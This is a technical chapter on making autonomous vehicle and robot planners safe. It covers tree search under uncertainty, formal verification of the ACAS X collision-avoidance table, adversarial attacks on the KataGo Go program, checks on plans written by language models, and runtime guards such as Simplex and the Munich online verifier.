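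Allowing for everything an obstacle might do can also leave the robot with nowhere to go. A pedestrian who moves at up to 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds, a circle of 113 square metres. If the robot can stop within one second, its planner can end every plan with a stop and only has to avoid a circle with a radius of 2 metres. The pedestrian may still walk into the robot after it has stopped, so the requirement must be that the robot is not moving when they touch.

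## Search under uncertainty and search guided by learned models

A planner that allows for everything a pedestrian might do can end up with no safe move. It can instead weigh each outcome by its probability and accept a small risk. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, in which an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities.

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid world in which 70% of moves go as intended, 15% slip to the left and 15% slip to the right. If the example rover slipped like this, its six-action plan for site A would work in 17% of runs, because all five moves have to succeed (0.7⁵). The rover needs a policy that gives an action for every state it might end up in. Replaying one run can't confirm that a policy is good, so a checker has to calculate the probability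 of success over all possible runs.

Dynamic programming finds the best action for every state in advance. Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead only from the current state, so it can handle problems with too many states to list.

### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses

The algorithm builds a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time:

1. Start at the current state and move down the tree, choosing an action at each node by a selection rule and drawing its outcome at random.
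2. On leaving the tree, add the new state as a node.
3. Estimate the new state's value, for example by simulating random actions to the end.
4. Add the result to the average of every action chosen on the way down.

When the time runs out, the planner carries out the action it has tried most often at the top of the tree. The best-known selection rule, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

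average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the node, n is the number that chose this action, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials. Suppose that after 100 simulations, east has averaged 0.6 over 80 trials and north 0.5 over 20. With c = 1, east scores 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84 and north 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next simulation tries north.

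### What a fixed budget leaves open

The inventors of UCT claimed in 2006 that it settles on the best action as the number of simulations grows. According to *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), their argument needs an assumption about random fluctuations that is unlikely to hold in general. Part of the difficulty, according to *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014), is that UCT's formula for the exploration bonus comes from a theorem about independent samples from one unchanging source, but the rewards at a node change as the search below it learns.

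Even when the search does settle on the best action, it may take far too long. In a chain of ten decisions, for example, suppose that continuing to the end earns a reward of 1, while leaving at the first decision earns 0.9, at the second 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the last. Early simulations make leaving at once look best, so the search rarely gets far enough to find the 1. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in a 2007 analysis of this problem and extended the analysis to the search used in the Go program AlphaGo. They proved that for a chain of length D, the total reward lost with AlphaGo's search can be at least about 2 to the power 2ᵏ, where k is only slightly smaller than D for long chains. This is about 18 billion billion when k = 6, and the bound for UCT itself is even larger.

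This result means that a proof of eventual convergence can't show that the search meets a requirement on its answer after 10,000 simulations. The chain isn't a realistic planning problem for a vehicle, though, and tree search works well on many real problems.

A more practical problem is that simulations can miss rare disasters. Suppose a rover can cross a steep slope for a reward of 1 or take a detour for 0.9. It overturns in one slope crossing out of 1,000, and its operators score overturning as −1,000. The slope's true average reward is therefore about zero, so the detour is much better. But if the planner simulates 500 crossings, there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that the rover never overturns, and the planner then prefers the slope. With 5,000 crossings, that chance falls to 0.7%.

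Engineers can make the simulator overturn the rover in one crossing out of ten and give each of those results a hundredth of the normal weight. The averages stay correct, and 500 crossings will almost certainly include a rollover. This only works for dangers built into the simulator. For a small model, a probabilistic model checker can compute the exact risk of a given policy without sampling.

### Comparing the ACAS X table with a proof

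ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system from the first section, does its search before the flight, so verifiers can examine the resulting table. The scores in the table reflect a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilots. Its predecessor, TCAS, instead follows rules that people wrote. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

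Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked a development version of this table. A near collision here means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The system can't always prevent this, since two aircraft may already be too close when it first detects them. The team therefore asked whether the table gives a safe advisory whenever one exists. They worked in three steps:

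1. For each advisory, they derived a safe region, which is a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory never leads to a near collision.
2. They proved this property in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.
3. They compared the table's advisory with the safe regions at every point stored in the table.

Under the advisory "do not climb", the pilot flies the highest allowed path by levelling off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The pilot may also descend, so the other aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above this path whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally. The proof covers every moment of the flight, but the team also turned this condition into formulas that a computer can check with simple arithmetic, so the comparison did not have to simulate an endless number of possible flights from each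 point.

Jeannin and colleagues compared the table's advisories with the safe regions at 648,591,384,375 points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory was outside its safe region and another advisory was inside its own. Assuming that pilots react after three seconds, they found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory was provably safe, so it isn't the share of safe advice.

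In one counterexample, two aircraft fly towards each other, 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Ours climbs at 50 feet per second, and the other, 1,200 feet higher, descends at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart, and pass safely. But the table's advisory is "do not climb", so our pilot levels off after gaining 155 feet. When the aircraft meet after 22 seconds, the other has descended to 89 feet above our starting altitude, only 66 feet below us. An advisory to climb at 25 feet per second or more would have kept them over 250 feet apart vertically.

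The cause was largely an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) add in their fuller account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, that the development team had independently found a very similar fault through simulation. The verifiers turned many other counterexamples into test encounters for the complete system.

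ACAS X resolved many of these encounters with a second advisory a little later. The first proof had assumed that pilots follow one advisory forever, so it rejected advice that the system would have corrected in time. The team then proved larger regions that allow for a later correction:

| Check | Points compared | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| One advisory followed forever (2015, three-second delay) | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion |
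| One advisory followed forever (2016, various assumptions about pilots) | About 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion |
| Later advisories allowed (2016, various assumptions about pilots) | 648.6 billion | 32 to 899 million |

The 2016 account limits the first kind of check to points where no advisory is yet in force. Counterexamples make up nearly 8% of those points, rather than 2.3%. The last row is the most important for safety, because it contains cases that later advice may be unable to correct. Not all of these cases are dangerous, because the safe regions leave out some safe situations. Each count also weights all points equally, although some combinations of speed and position hardly ever occur in flight.

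Despite the proof and the complete comparison, Jeannin and colleagues call the result a thorough test of the table, not a verification. In flight, ACAS X interpolates scores between the table's stored points, so an advisory can score highest between points without scoring highest at any neighbouring point. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "no advisory" scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" each score 5 and "no advisory" still scores 6, so the system gives no advisory. The comparison also left out in-flight score adjustments, such as those for nearby ground, and assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

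Later work relaxed some of these limits. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre independently. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof also took hundreds of hours of human work, and gives a method for deriving the explicit safe region automatically. The regions don't depend on the table, so developers can reuse them whenever they optimise a new version of it.

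### Search guided by a neural network

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for a table. Programs such as AlphaGo's successors combine tree search with a neural network that has two outputs for each position. One is a probability for every possible next move, and the other is an estimate of the chance of winning, which replaces the random simulation in step 3. A typical selection rule is

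average value + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move. The search therefore concentrates on moves that the network rates highly. This is usually a great advantage, but an error in P can hide a move for a long time. Suppose P is 0.001 for a winning move, c is 1, and the program starts by valuing the move 0.5 below the current favourite. The bonus has to make up this gap, which takes at least 250,000 simulations, before the search tries the move even once.

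In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained a second program, the attacker, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to beat this particular opponent rather than to play Go well. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

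The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The team then trained a new attacker against the protected program, and it exploited a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

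More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

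KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. This worked against the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developers' continued training on such positions, which they tested by training new attackers against later versions of KataGo. The second was nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn, and the third was a new Go program that used a different kind of network, a vision transformer.

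| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
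| After nine rounds of training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence made attacks harder, and the fall from 81% to 4% shows that extra search can sometimes defeat a particular attack. But none of the defences stopped newly trained attackers. Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, so a defence that passes a test against known attacks may still fail against a new one.

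### What this means for a vehicle's planner

The experiments show that a system can perform very well on average and still make errors a novice would avoid. People had used KataGo for years without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, anyone exploiting the weakness. These win rates don't estimate how often a vehicle would fail, because nothing in a rover's surroundings is trying to exploit its planner. A team with a learned component in its planner could train its own attacker, as a form of the falsification described earlier, but an unsuccessful attacker wouldn't prove that the planner has no such weaknesses.

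KataGo's mistakes were bad but legal moves, because the program itself enforces the rules of Go. Engineers can similarly separate a vehicle's neural network from its safety check. If the network only decides the order in which a planner examines candidates, and the check still tests every action or path, errors in the network can't make an unsafe path pass. In MLNav, which Daftry and colleagues proposed for Mars rovers, a network predicts which paths are likely to pass the collision check, and the planner runs the unchanged check on those paths first.

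A* with a learned heuristic may return a suboptimal plan because the network can overestimate, usually by an unknown amount. The planner can still calculate how far its plan could be from optimal if it also uses an admissible heuristic, as an anytime planner does. If it also discards candidates with poor network scores, it may miss the only plan. Misleading estimates can always slow the search, so showing that the planner meets a deadline requires separate evidence.

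### Language models that write plans, models or heuristics

Language models can propose a plan in seconds from a description in plain English, but the plan may be wrong. A common remedy is to let an external program accept or reject it. A plan validator can do this if the domain model and goal are already written in a formal language. If they aren't, a language model may have to write them too.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested this second case in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, using planning problems and finished plans written in English from the benchmark PlanBench. They used a language model to translate each problem and its plan into a formal model and a goal, then used the model checker NuSMV to determine whether the plan was valid. For comparison, they also had the same language model judge the plans directly.

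| Language model and method | No verdict | Accuracy of the verdicts given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgment | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, translation and model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, direct judgment | 0% | 99.6% |

Adding the model checker made the results worse for both language models. The model checker checks its input correctly, so the errors probably come from the translation. Some of GPT-5's translations also passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. Both language models are now old, and newer ones probably translate better. But a formal verdict is still only as reliable as the translation, and the table shows that treating every "valid" from NuSMV as a proof about the English plan would be misleading.

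*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) avoids translating each new rule by training a small network to estimate whether a language model has judged a plan correctly. The network learns from plans that a model checker has already labelled. Its predictions were over 90% accurate in four areas, including driving and indoor navigation, and each prediction comes with an estimated probability of being right. That probability can help a team decide which plans to inspect more closely, but it isn't a proof, and it depends on new plans resembling those used to calibrate it. Unusually, the paper counts a plan that breaks a rule as "safe" if the language model correctly reports the violation.

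### Reusable plans with a checked risk

Arya and colleagues had language models write policies for many maps at once and checked each policy again before using it on a new map. In their main example, a robot must visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. It must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid a collision on the way there with probability at least 0.7. These thresholds are far too low for a real vehicle, but the method works the same way with higher ones.

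The language model writes a short list of rules, such as "make any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal, unless it could slip into the obstacle's path". The probabilistic model checker PRISM then computes the worst-case probability for each requirement. If a rule list fails a requirement, the language model receives the states where it fails, the rule responsible and the risk of each move. In one early attempt, the robot avoided the obstacle on the way to the first goal with a probability of only 0.187. The feedback identified a rule that allowed risky moves, and the language model added a condition to exclude them.

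Before each run, the system checks its current rule list on the new map. If that list fails, the system tries others from its library, and if they all fail, it requests a new one. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the rule lists. The following table shows how often each method's policies met every requirement on maps not used to create them.

| Method | Random maps | Maps with a common layout |
|---|---|---|
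| Rule lists from the language model | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% |
| Decision trees with the same descriptive features | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Language model without feedback, same limit on attempts | 77.0% | 75.0% |

PRISM detects the roughly 10% of cases where the language model fails before the robot moves, so Arya and colleagues don't need the model to be reliable. A failure then delays or cancels the run. Checking a stored rule list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new one took about 13 minutes. Computing a separate policy for each of these maps took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list.

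In Pac-Man games of 50 or 100 steps, where the allowed risk was close to the lowest possible, none of the rule lists met the requirement, and neither did any policy from the other methods. PRISM also has to go through the states one by one, which limits the size of the problems it can handle. The probabilities hold only for the model. If a real robot slips in 40% of its moves instead of 30%, its risk of collision may be higher than PRISM calculated.

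### A language model plans two drives on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tried the idea on a real vehicle in the demonstration mentioned earlier. According to JPL, Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later along routes planned by generative AI. One of Anthropic's Claude models looked for hazards in images and slope data from orbit and chose the waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them on a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry values.

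The simulation could show that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software and that the predicted drive stayed within its limits, but it couldn't reveal a rock missing from the map it used. The two successful drives are also weak evidence of reliability. Two successes in two independent trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%, by the calculation used earlier for test results.

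### Mistranslated goals

How much an external check can do depends on which part the language model wrote:

| Written by the language model | What a check can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Every action is allowed and the plan reaches the goal | That the model and the goal are right |
| Policy | The probability of meeting each requirement in the model | That the real probabilities are the same |
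| Heuristic | The resulting plan is valid and, with a certificate, optimal | That the next search will finish in time |
| Domain model or goal | The syntax is correct and separately stated properties hold | That it expresses what the operator meant |

The mistake in the last row is the most dangerous because every later check relies on it. Suppose an operator asks the example rover to photograph site A and be back at the charging station. A language model translates this as "at some point the rover has photographed site A, and at some point it is at the charging station". The rover starts at the charging station, so the second half is true before it moves. The planner returns the six-action plan that ends at site A. A validator accepts this plan, and a certificate can prove that it is optimal. The correct goal requires both facts to hold at the same time, which takes 11 actions.

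A person who knows the notation can read a goal this short. For longer ones, the operator can supply a few example plans and say whether each should pass or fail. Here, the 11-action round trip should pass and the six-action plan should fail. The faulty goal accepts both, so a team that tests its translations only with good plans would miss the error.

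## Guarding the planner during operation

The checks made before the vehicle sets off can all miss a mistranslated goal, a wrong model or a bug in the search. A runtime guard limits the harm from such errors by checking the planner's output during operation and switching to a safe fallback when the check fails. It protects only against danger, so it won't intervene if the example rover's planner pursues the wrong goal without risking the battery.

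### Proposal, check and fallback

The best-known design, Simplex, combines a planner that nobody has fully verified with a verified monitor and a verified fallback. Every control period has four steps:

1. The planner proposes a command, such as an acceleration for the next 0.1 seconds.
2. The monitor predicts the vehicle's state after that command.
3. It checks whether the fallback could keep the vehicle safe from that state onwards.
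4. If so, the vehicle follows the planner's command. If not, the fallback takes over.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The fallback can be far less capable than the planner. For example, a car's fallback may only be able to brake.

Step 3 has to look ahead because a crash can become unavoidable while the vehicle is still within its safety limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can't brake in time. To avoid such situations, *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states. Every state in the set satisfies the safety limits, and if the fallback takes over while the system is in the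 set, it keeps the system there.

If the vehicle starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one. When the monitor accepts a command, it has already checked that the next state is recoverable. When it rejects a command, the fallback starts from a recoverable state and keeps the vehicle in the recoverable set. This reasoning, the same as for recursive feasibility, doesn't depend on how the planner works, so a team can replace the planner without redoing the proof. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that a team using a guard still needs some confidence in the planner itself.

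The proof depends on the monitor and the fallback running in every control period. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash either one and leave the vehicle unprotected.

### A car that needs 15 metres to stop

Consider a car that drives at 10 metres per second towards a parked truck. Its fallback takes 0.5 seconds to apply the brakes and then slows the car by 5 metres per second squared. With speed v, reaction time t and braking a, the stopping distance is

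v × t + v²/(2a) = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres

The monitor runs ten times per second, and the car covers 1 metre in each period. When the car is 16.4 metres from the truck, the planner proposes to keep the same speed. This would leave 15.4 metres, so the monitor accepts. In the next period, the same proposal would leave 14.4 metres, so the monitor rejects it. The car then brakes and stops 0.4 metres from the truck.

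The monitor's decision depends on the car's speed as well as its position. If the planner had proposed to accelerate by 2 metres per second squared with 16.4 metres left, the car would have reached 10.2 metres per second with 15.4 metres left. It would then have needed 15.5 metres to stop, so the monitor would have rejected the command.

A monitor that checked only the current position would still accept at 15.4 metres and brake at 14.4, and the car would hit the truck at 2.4 metres per second. Engineers can avoid this by adding a margin that covers the largest possible change in state over one period.

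The 15 metres also depend on the road. If the fallback starts with exactly 15 metres left, the result is:

| Actual braking (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Speed on reaching the truck (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 21.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 7.7 |

In the last three rows, the proof's assumption about friction is false, although the monitor works as designed and the proof contains no mistake. The team could design for 3 metres per second squared, but the guard would then intervene 6.7 metres too early on every dry road. It could also let the car estimate the friction, but safety would depend on that estimate.

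For many vehicles, no simple formula describes the recoverable states, or the only simple formula is very cautious. The guard can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state and accept the command if the simulation safely reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better in changing surroundings, but longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

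Simulation can also remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. The guard stores the last fallback trajectory that passed its check, and the vehicle follows it if the fallback program fails to produce a new one that passes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this design is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

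### Checking each trajectory in traffic

A parked truck stays where it is, but other road users move. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, present a guard that aims for "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the steps:

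1. Any planner proposes a trajectory, usually based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The guard computes every place that each of them could legally reach over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car can still avoid all those places.
4. From that point, it plans an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a permitted place.
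5. If it succeeds, the car may follow the trajectory up to that point. Otherwise the car continues with the last trajectory that passed, including its emergency manoeuvre.

Step 2 is a form of reachability analysis. According to *The accident preventers* (2020), a statement from the Technical University of Munich, the guard predicts movements three to six seconds ahead. To save time, it uses simplified models of road users that can move more freely than real ones, so the predicted areas cover every legal movement a real road user could make.

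For step 4, Pek and Althoff calculate the gap the car needs behind another vehicle. This gap is the car's stopping distance from the example minus the other vehicle's braking distance. If both drive at 10 metres per second and the vehicle in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 15 − 6.25 = 8.75 metres.

Swerving can sometimes start later than braking. With the limits from the tests, a car at 10 metres per second needs 15.5 metres to stop but only 12.4 metres to move into the next lane. The guard still tries braking first because passengers usually prefer it, and the car can swerve only if that lane is free.

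Pek and Althoff tested the guard in 127 drives with a BMW. In one test, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car sway from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy, and the guard stopped the car just before the dummy. Other tests used a foam pedestrian and simulated vehicles that cut in. The car avoided a collision every time. In the three drives that Pek and Althoff describe, each check took 13 to 26 milliseconds.

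By the earlier rule of thumb, 127 random trials without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 2.4%, and these trials were not random. The proof is therefore the main evidence for safety. The drives show that a real car can follow the emergency manoeuvres and that the guard is fast enough.

### How often the guard would intervene

A guard that brakes all the time would be safe but useless, so Pek and Althoff measured how often the guard would intervene in normal driving. They recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich during afternoon commuter traffic, then ran the guard on the recordings. They made four drives of about 23 minutes each and analysed the one with the most interventions. In that drive, 101 of the guard's 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. If the checks were evenly spaced, the guard would have been in control for about 23 seconds.

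Pek and Althoff examined each failed check and judged whether the situation was really unsafe:

| Cause | Failed checks | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| Data about the surroundings were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped onto the road | 3 | Yes |
| The guard had no right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The solver failed to find an emergency manoeuvre | 14 | No |
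| A vehicle in front drove off the map into a car park | 7 | No |

The unjustified interventions made up 0.87% of all checks. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Most seem avoidable, since a developer can add right-of-way rules and repair a solver. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that could help with such rules.

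The results might differ if a planner were driving. A planner can keep the required gap, which would remove the most common justified cause, but it may also make mistakes that a human driver wouldn't. The recordings also can't show how traffic behind the car would have reacted to sudden braking.

Pek's dissertation, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), reports user studies with an adaptive cruise control system in which the guard seemed to make passengers feel safer and more comfortable. Interventions therefore don't necessarily make a ride feel worse.

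### Safe distances as a driving rule

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) uses a few formulas for safe distances and a required response instead of predicting every legal movement. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed it in 2017. For two cars in the same lane, the formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate during its reaction time and then brakes at least as hard as a set minimum, while the front car brakes no harder than a set maximum.

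In the example with both cars at 10 metres per second, suppose the rear car could accelerate by 2 metres per second squared for half a second. It would cover 5.25 metres, reach 11 metres per second and need another 12.1 metres to stop. The front car needs 6.25 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 5.25 + 12.1 − 6.25 = 11.1 metres. If the gap gets smaller than this, the rear car has to brake until the gap is safe again.

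These formulas are quick to calculate and easy to inspect, but the guarantee depends on the chosen limits. If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, the rear car may need up to 17.35 metres to stop but has only 11.1, even though it obeyed the rule.

Pek and Althoff object that RSS lacks a formal specification and relies on other road users following common-sense rules, which they may break. Their own guard relies on a similar assumption because it predicts only legal movements, though it can adjust its prediction once a road user breaks the rules.

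### Shields for discrete decisions

In a Markov decision process, a guard called a shield can remove dangerous actions before the planner chooses. The planner then picks the best of the remaining actions, so it can often avoid switching to a fallback.

The example rover could use a shield to make sure it can always return to the charging station. Suppose it is in cell (3,3), four moves from the station, with 5 units of charge. Any move would leave it with 4 units. The shield allows a move west because the return trip would then take three moves, but it blocks moves north, south and east because the return trip would take five.

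This shield needs only the rover's position and battery level, which gives 100 × 21 = 2,100 states instead of the planner's 67,200. The shield would still have 2,100 states with fifteen sites, because the photographs don't affect the return trip. Keeping a vehicle safe can therefore be a much smaller problem than planning its mission.

Random outcomes make the shield's decision harder. If each move has a one-in-ten chance of using charge without moving the rover, no amount of charge guarantees the return. The rover completes a four-move return in 92% of cases with 5 units and in 98% with 6, so a shield with a 95% threshold would require 6 units. The remaining risk adds up over many returns, as the risk per time step does in motion planning.

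Hobbs and colleagues note that developers also use shields while a system learns by trial and error, so that it can explore without taking dangerous actions.

### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) guards a human pilot instead of a planner. The US Air Force began installing it in F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

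The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now. When that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain, the system starts the recovery. It always rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could verify this single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots already knew it from their training.

Hobbs and colleagues list the developers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order was critical to the system's acceptance, though it seems odd for a collision avoidance system. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

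The developers therefore needed to know when a recovery counts as needless. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A longer warning time would protect better against errors in the terrain map but cause more false alarms.

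The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm does little harm. The 54 unjustified failures in the Munich recording would be far too many by the F-16 pilots' standard, but a brief slowdown in a car is less disruptive than a pull-up in a fighter.

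### What driving companies disclose

Autonomous driving companies now use large learned models to propose trajectories, and some describe onboard checks on those trajectories. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that a separate validation layer in the company's robotaxis verifies the trajectories from its generative model. According to Virgilio's *Esistono scorciatoie AI per la guida autonoma?*, an Italian news article, the layer takes into account the laws of physics, traffic rules and the risk of collision, and it can intervene.

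NVIDIA describes a comparable arrangement for its software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a learned system does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA says the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. "Guardrails" could mean a check of every trajectory or just emergency braking, so it's unclear whether this is a Simplex design.

A fallback also needs working hardware. Fox News reports that Waymo's cars have a secondary braking system, redundant steering and independent power sources for critical systems.

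Waymo's 2025 post reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but this figure covers the whole system. The post doesn't report how often the validation layer intervenes, how many interventions are unnecessary or which assumptions about other road users are built into the layer. Outsiders therefore can't compare the layer with the guard from Munich or tell how much it contributes to the safety record.

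### Errors that planner and guard share

If the perception software misses a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same list of objects will approve a path through that person. Suppose the software misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a guard with its own sensor misses one in 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss only one in a million. With shared perception, the combined miss rate stays at one in 10,000. Real errors are rarely independent, since fog or darkness can affect several sensors at once.

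Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough. Using different types of sensors reduces shared errors, but according to the company's 2025 post, one foundation model produces both the trajectories and the signals used to validate them. A mistake in that model could produce a bad trajectory and also cause the validation layer to accept it, unless that layer also has independent information.

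Even a guard that uses the same perception data as the planner can catch the planner's own mistakes. In the Apollo collision described earlier, the car had detected the stopped vehicle early enough that a guard with the same data could have braked in time.

Engineers can also monitor the guard's input data, for example by checking that each sensor is still sending signals and that its values are plausible. Without such checks, a faulty attitude sensor could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

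### Caution that costs performance

A guard has to allow for obstacles the sensors can't detect. If their range is 30 metres, the car from the example can drive at no more than 15 metres per second, because its stopping distance at that speed is 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres. Better sensors or brakes would raise this limit, but a faster planner wouldn't.

A gentle fallback also reduces performance, because the guard has to intervene much earlier. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared for the passengers' comfort, it needs 30 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, instead of 15 with harder braking. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise between comfort and fewer interventions.

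Planners can reduce the loss of driving performance by taking the guard's limits into account. If the planner already leaves the required gap, the guard rarely has to act. Matthias Althoff, one of the Munich guard's developers, said in TUM's statement that simulations based on real traffic showed no loss of performance. The result could differ in other traffic, or with a more cautious guard or worse sensors.

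### Switching back and forth

After the fallback brakes briefly, the car is slower and may pass the check again. The planner then accelerates and fails the next check, so the fallback brakes again. In theory every state along the way is recoverable, but the passengers get a jerky ride and the repeated changes wear out the actuators.

A common remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the vehicle meets a stricter condition. Auto GCAS, for example, completes its recovery only when the aircraft is clear of the terrain. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time, so that the vehicle can settle before the planner takes over again. Both methods keep the fallback in control for longer than safety requires.

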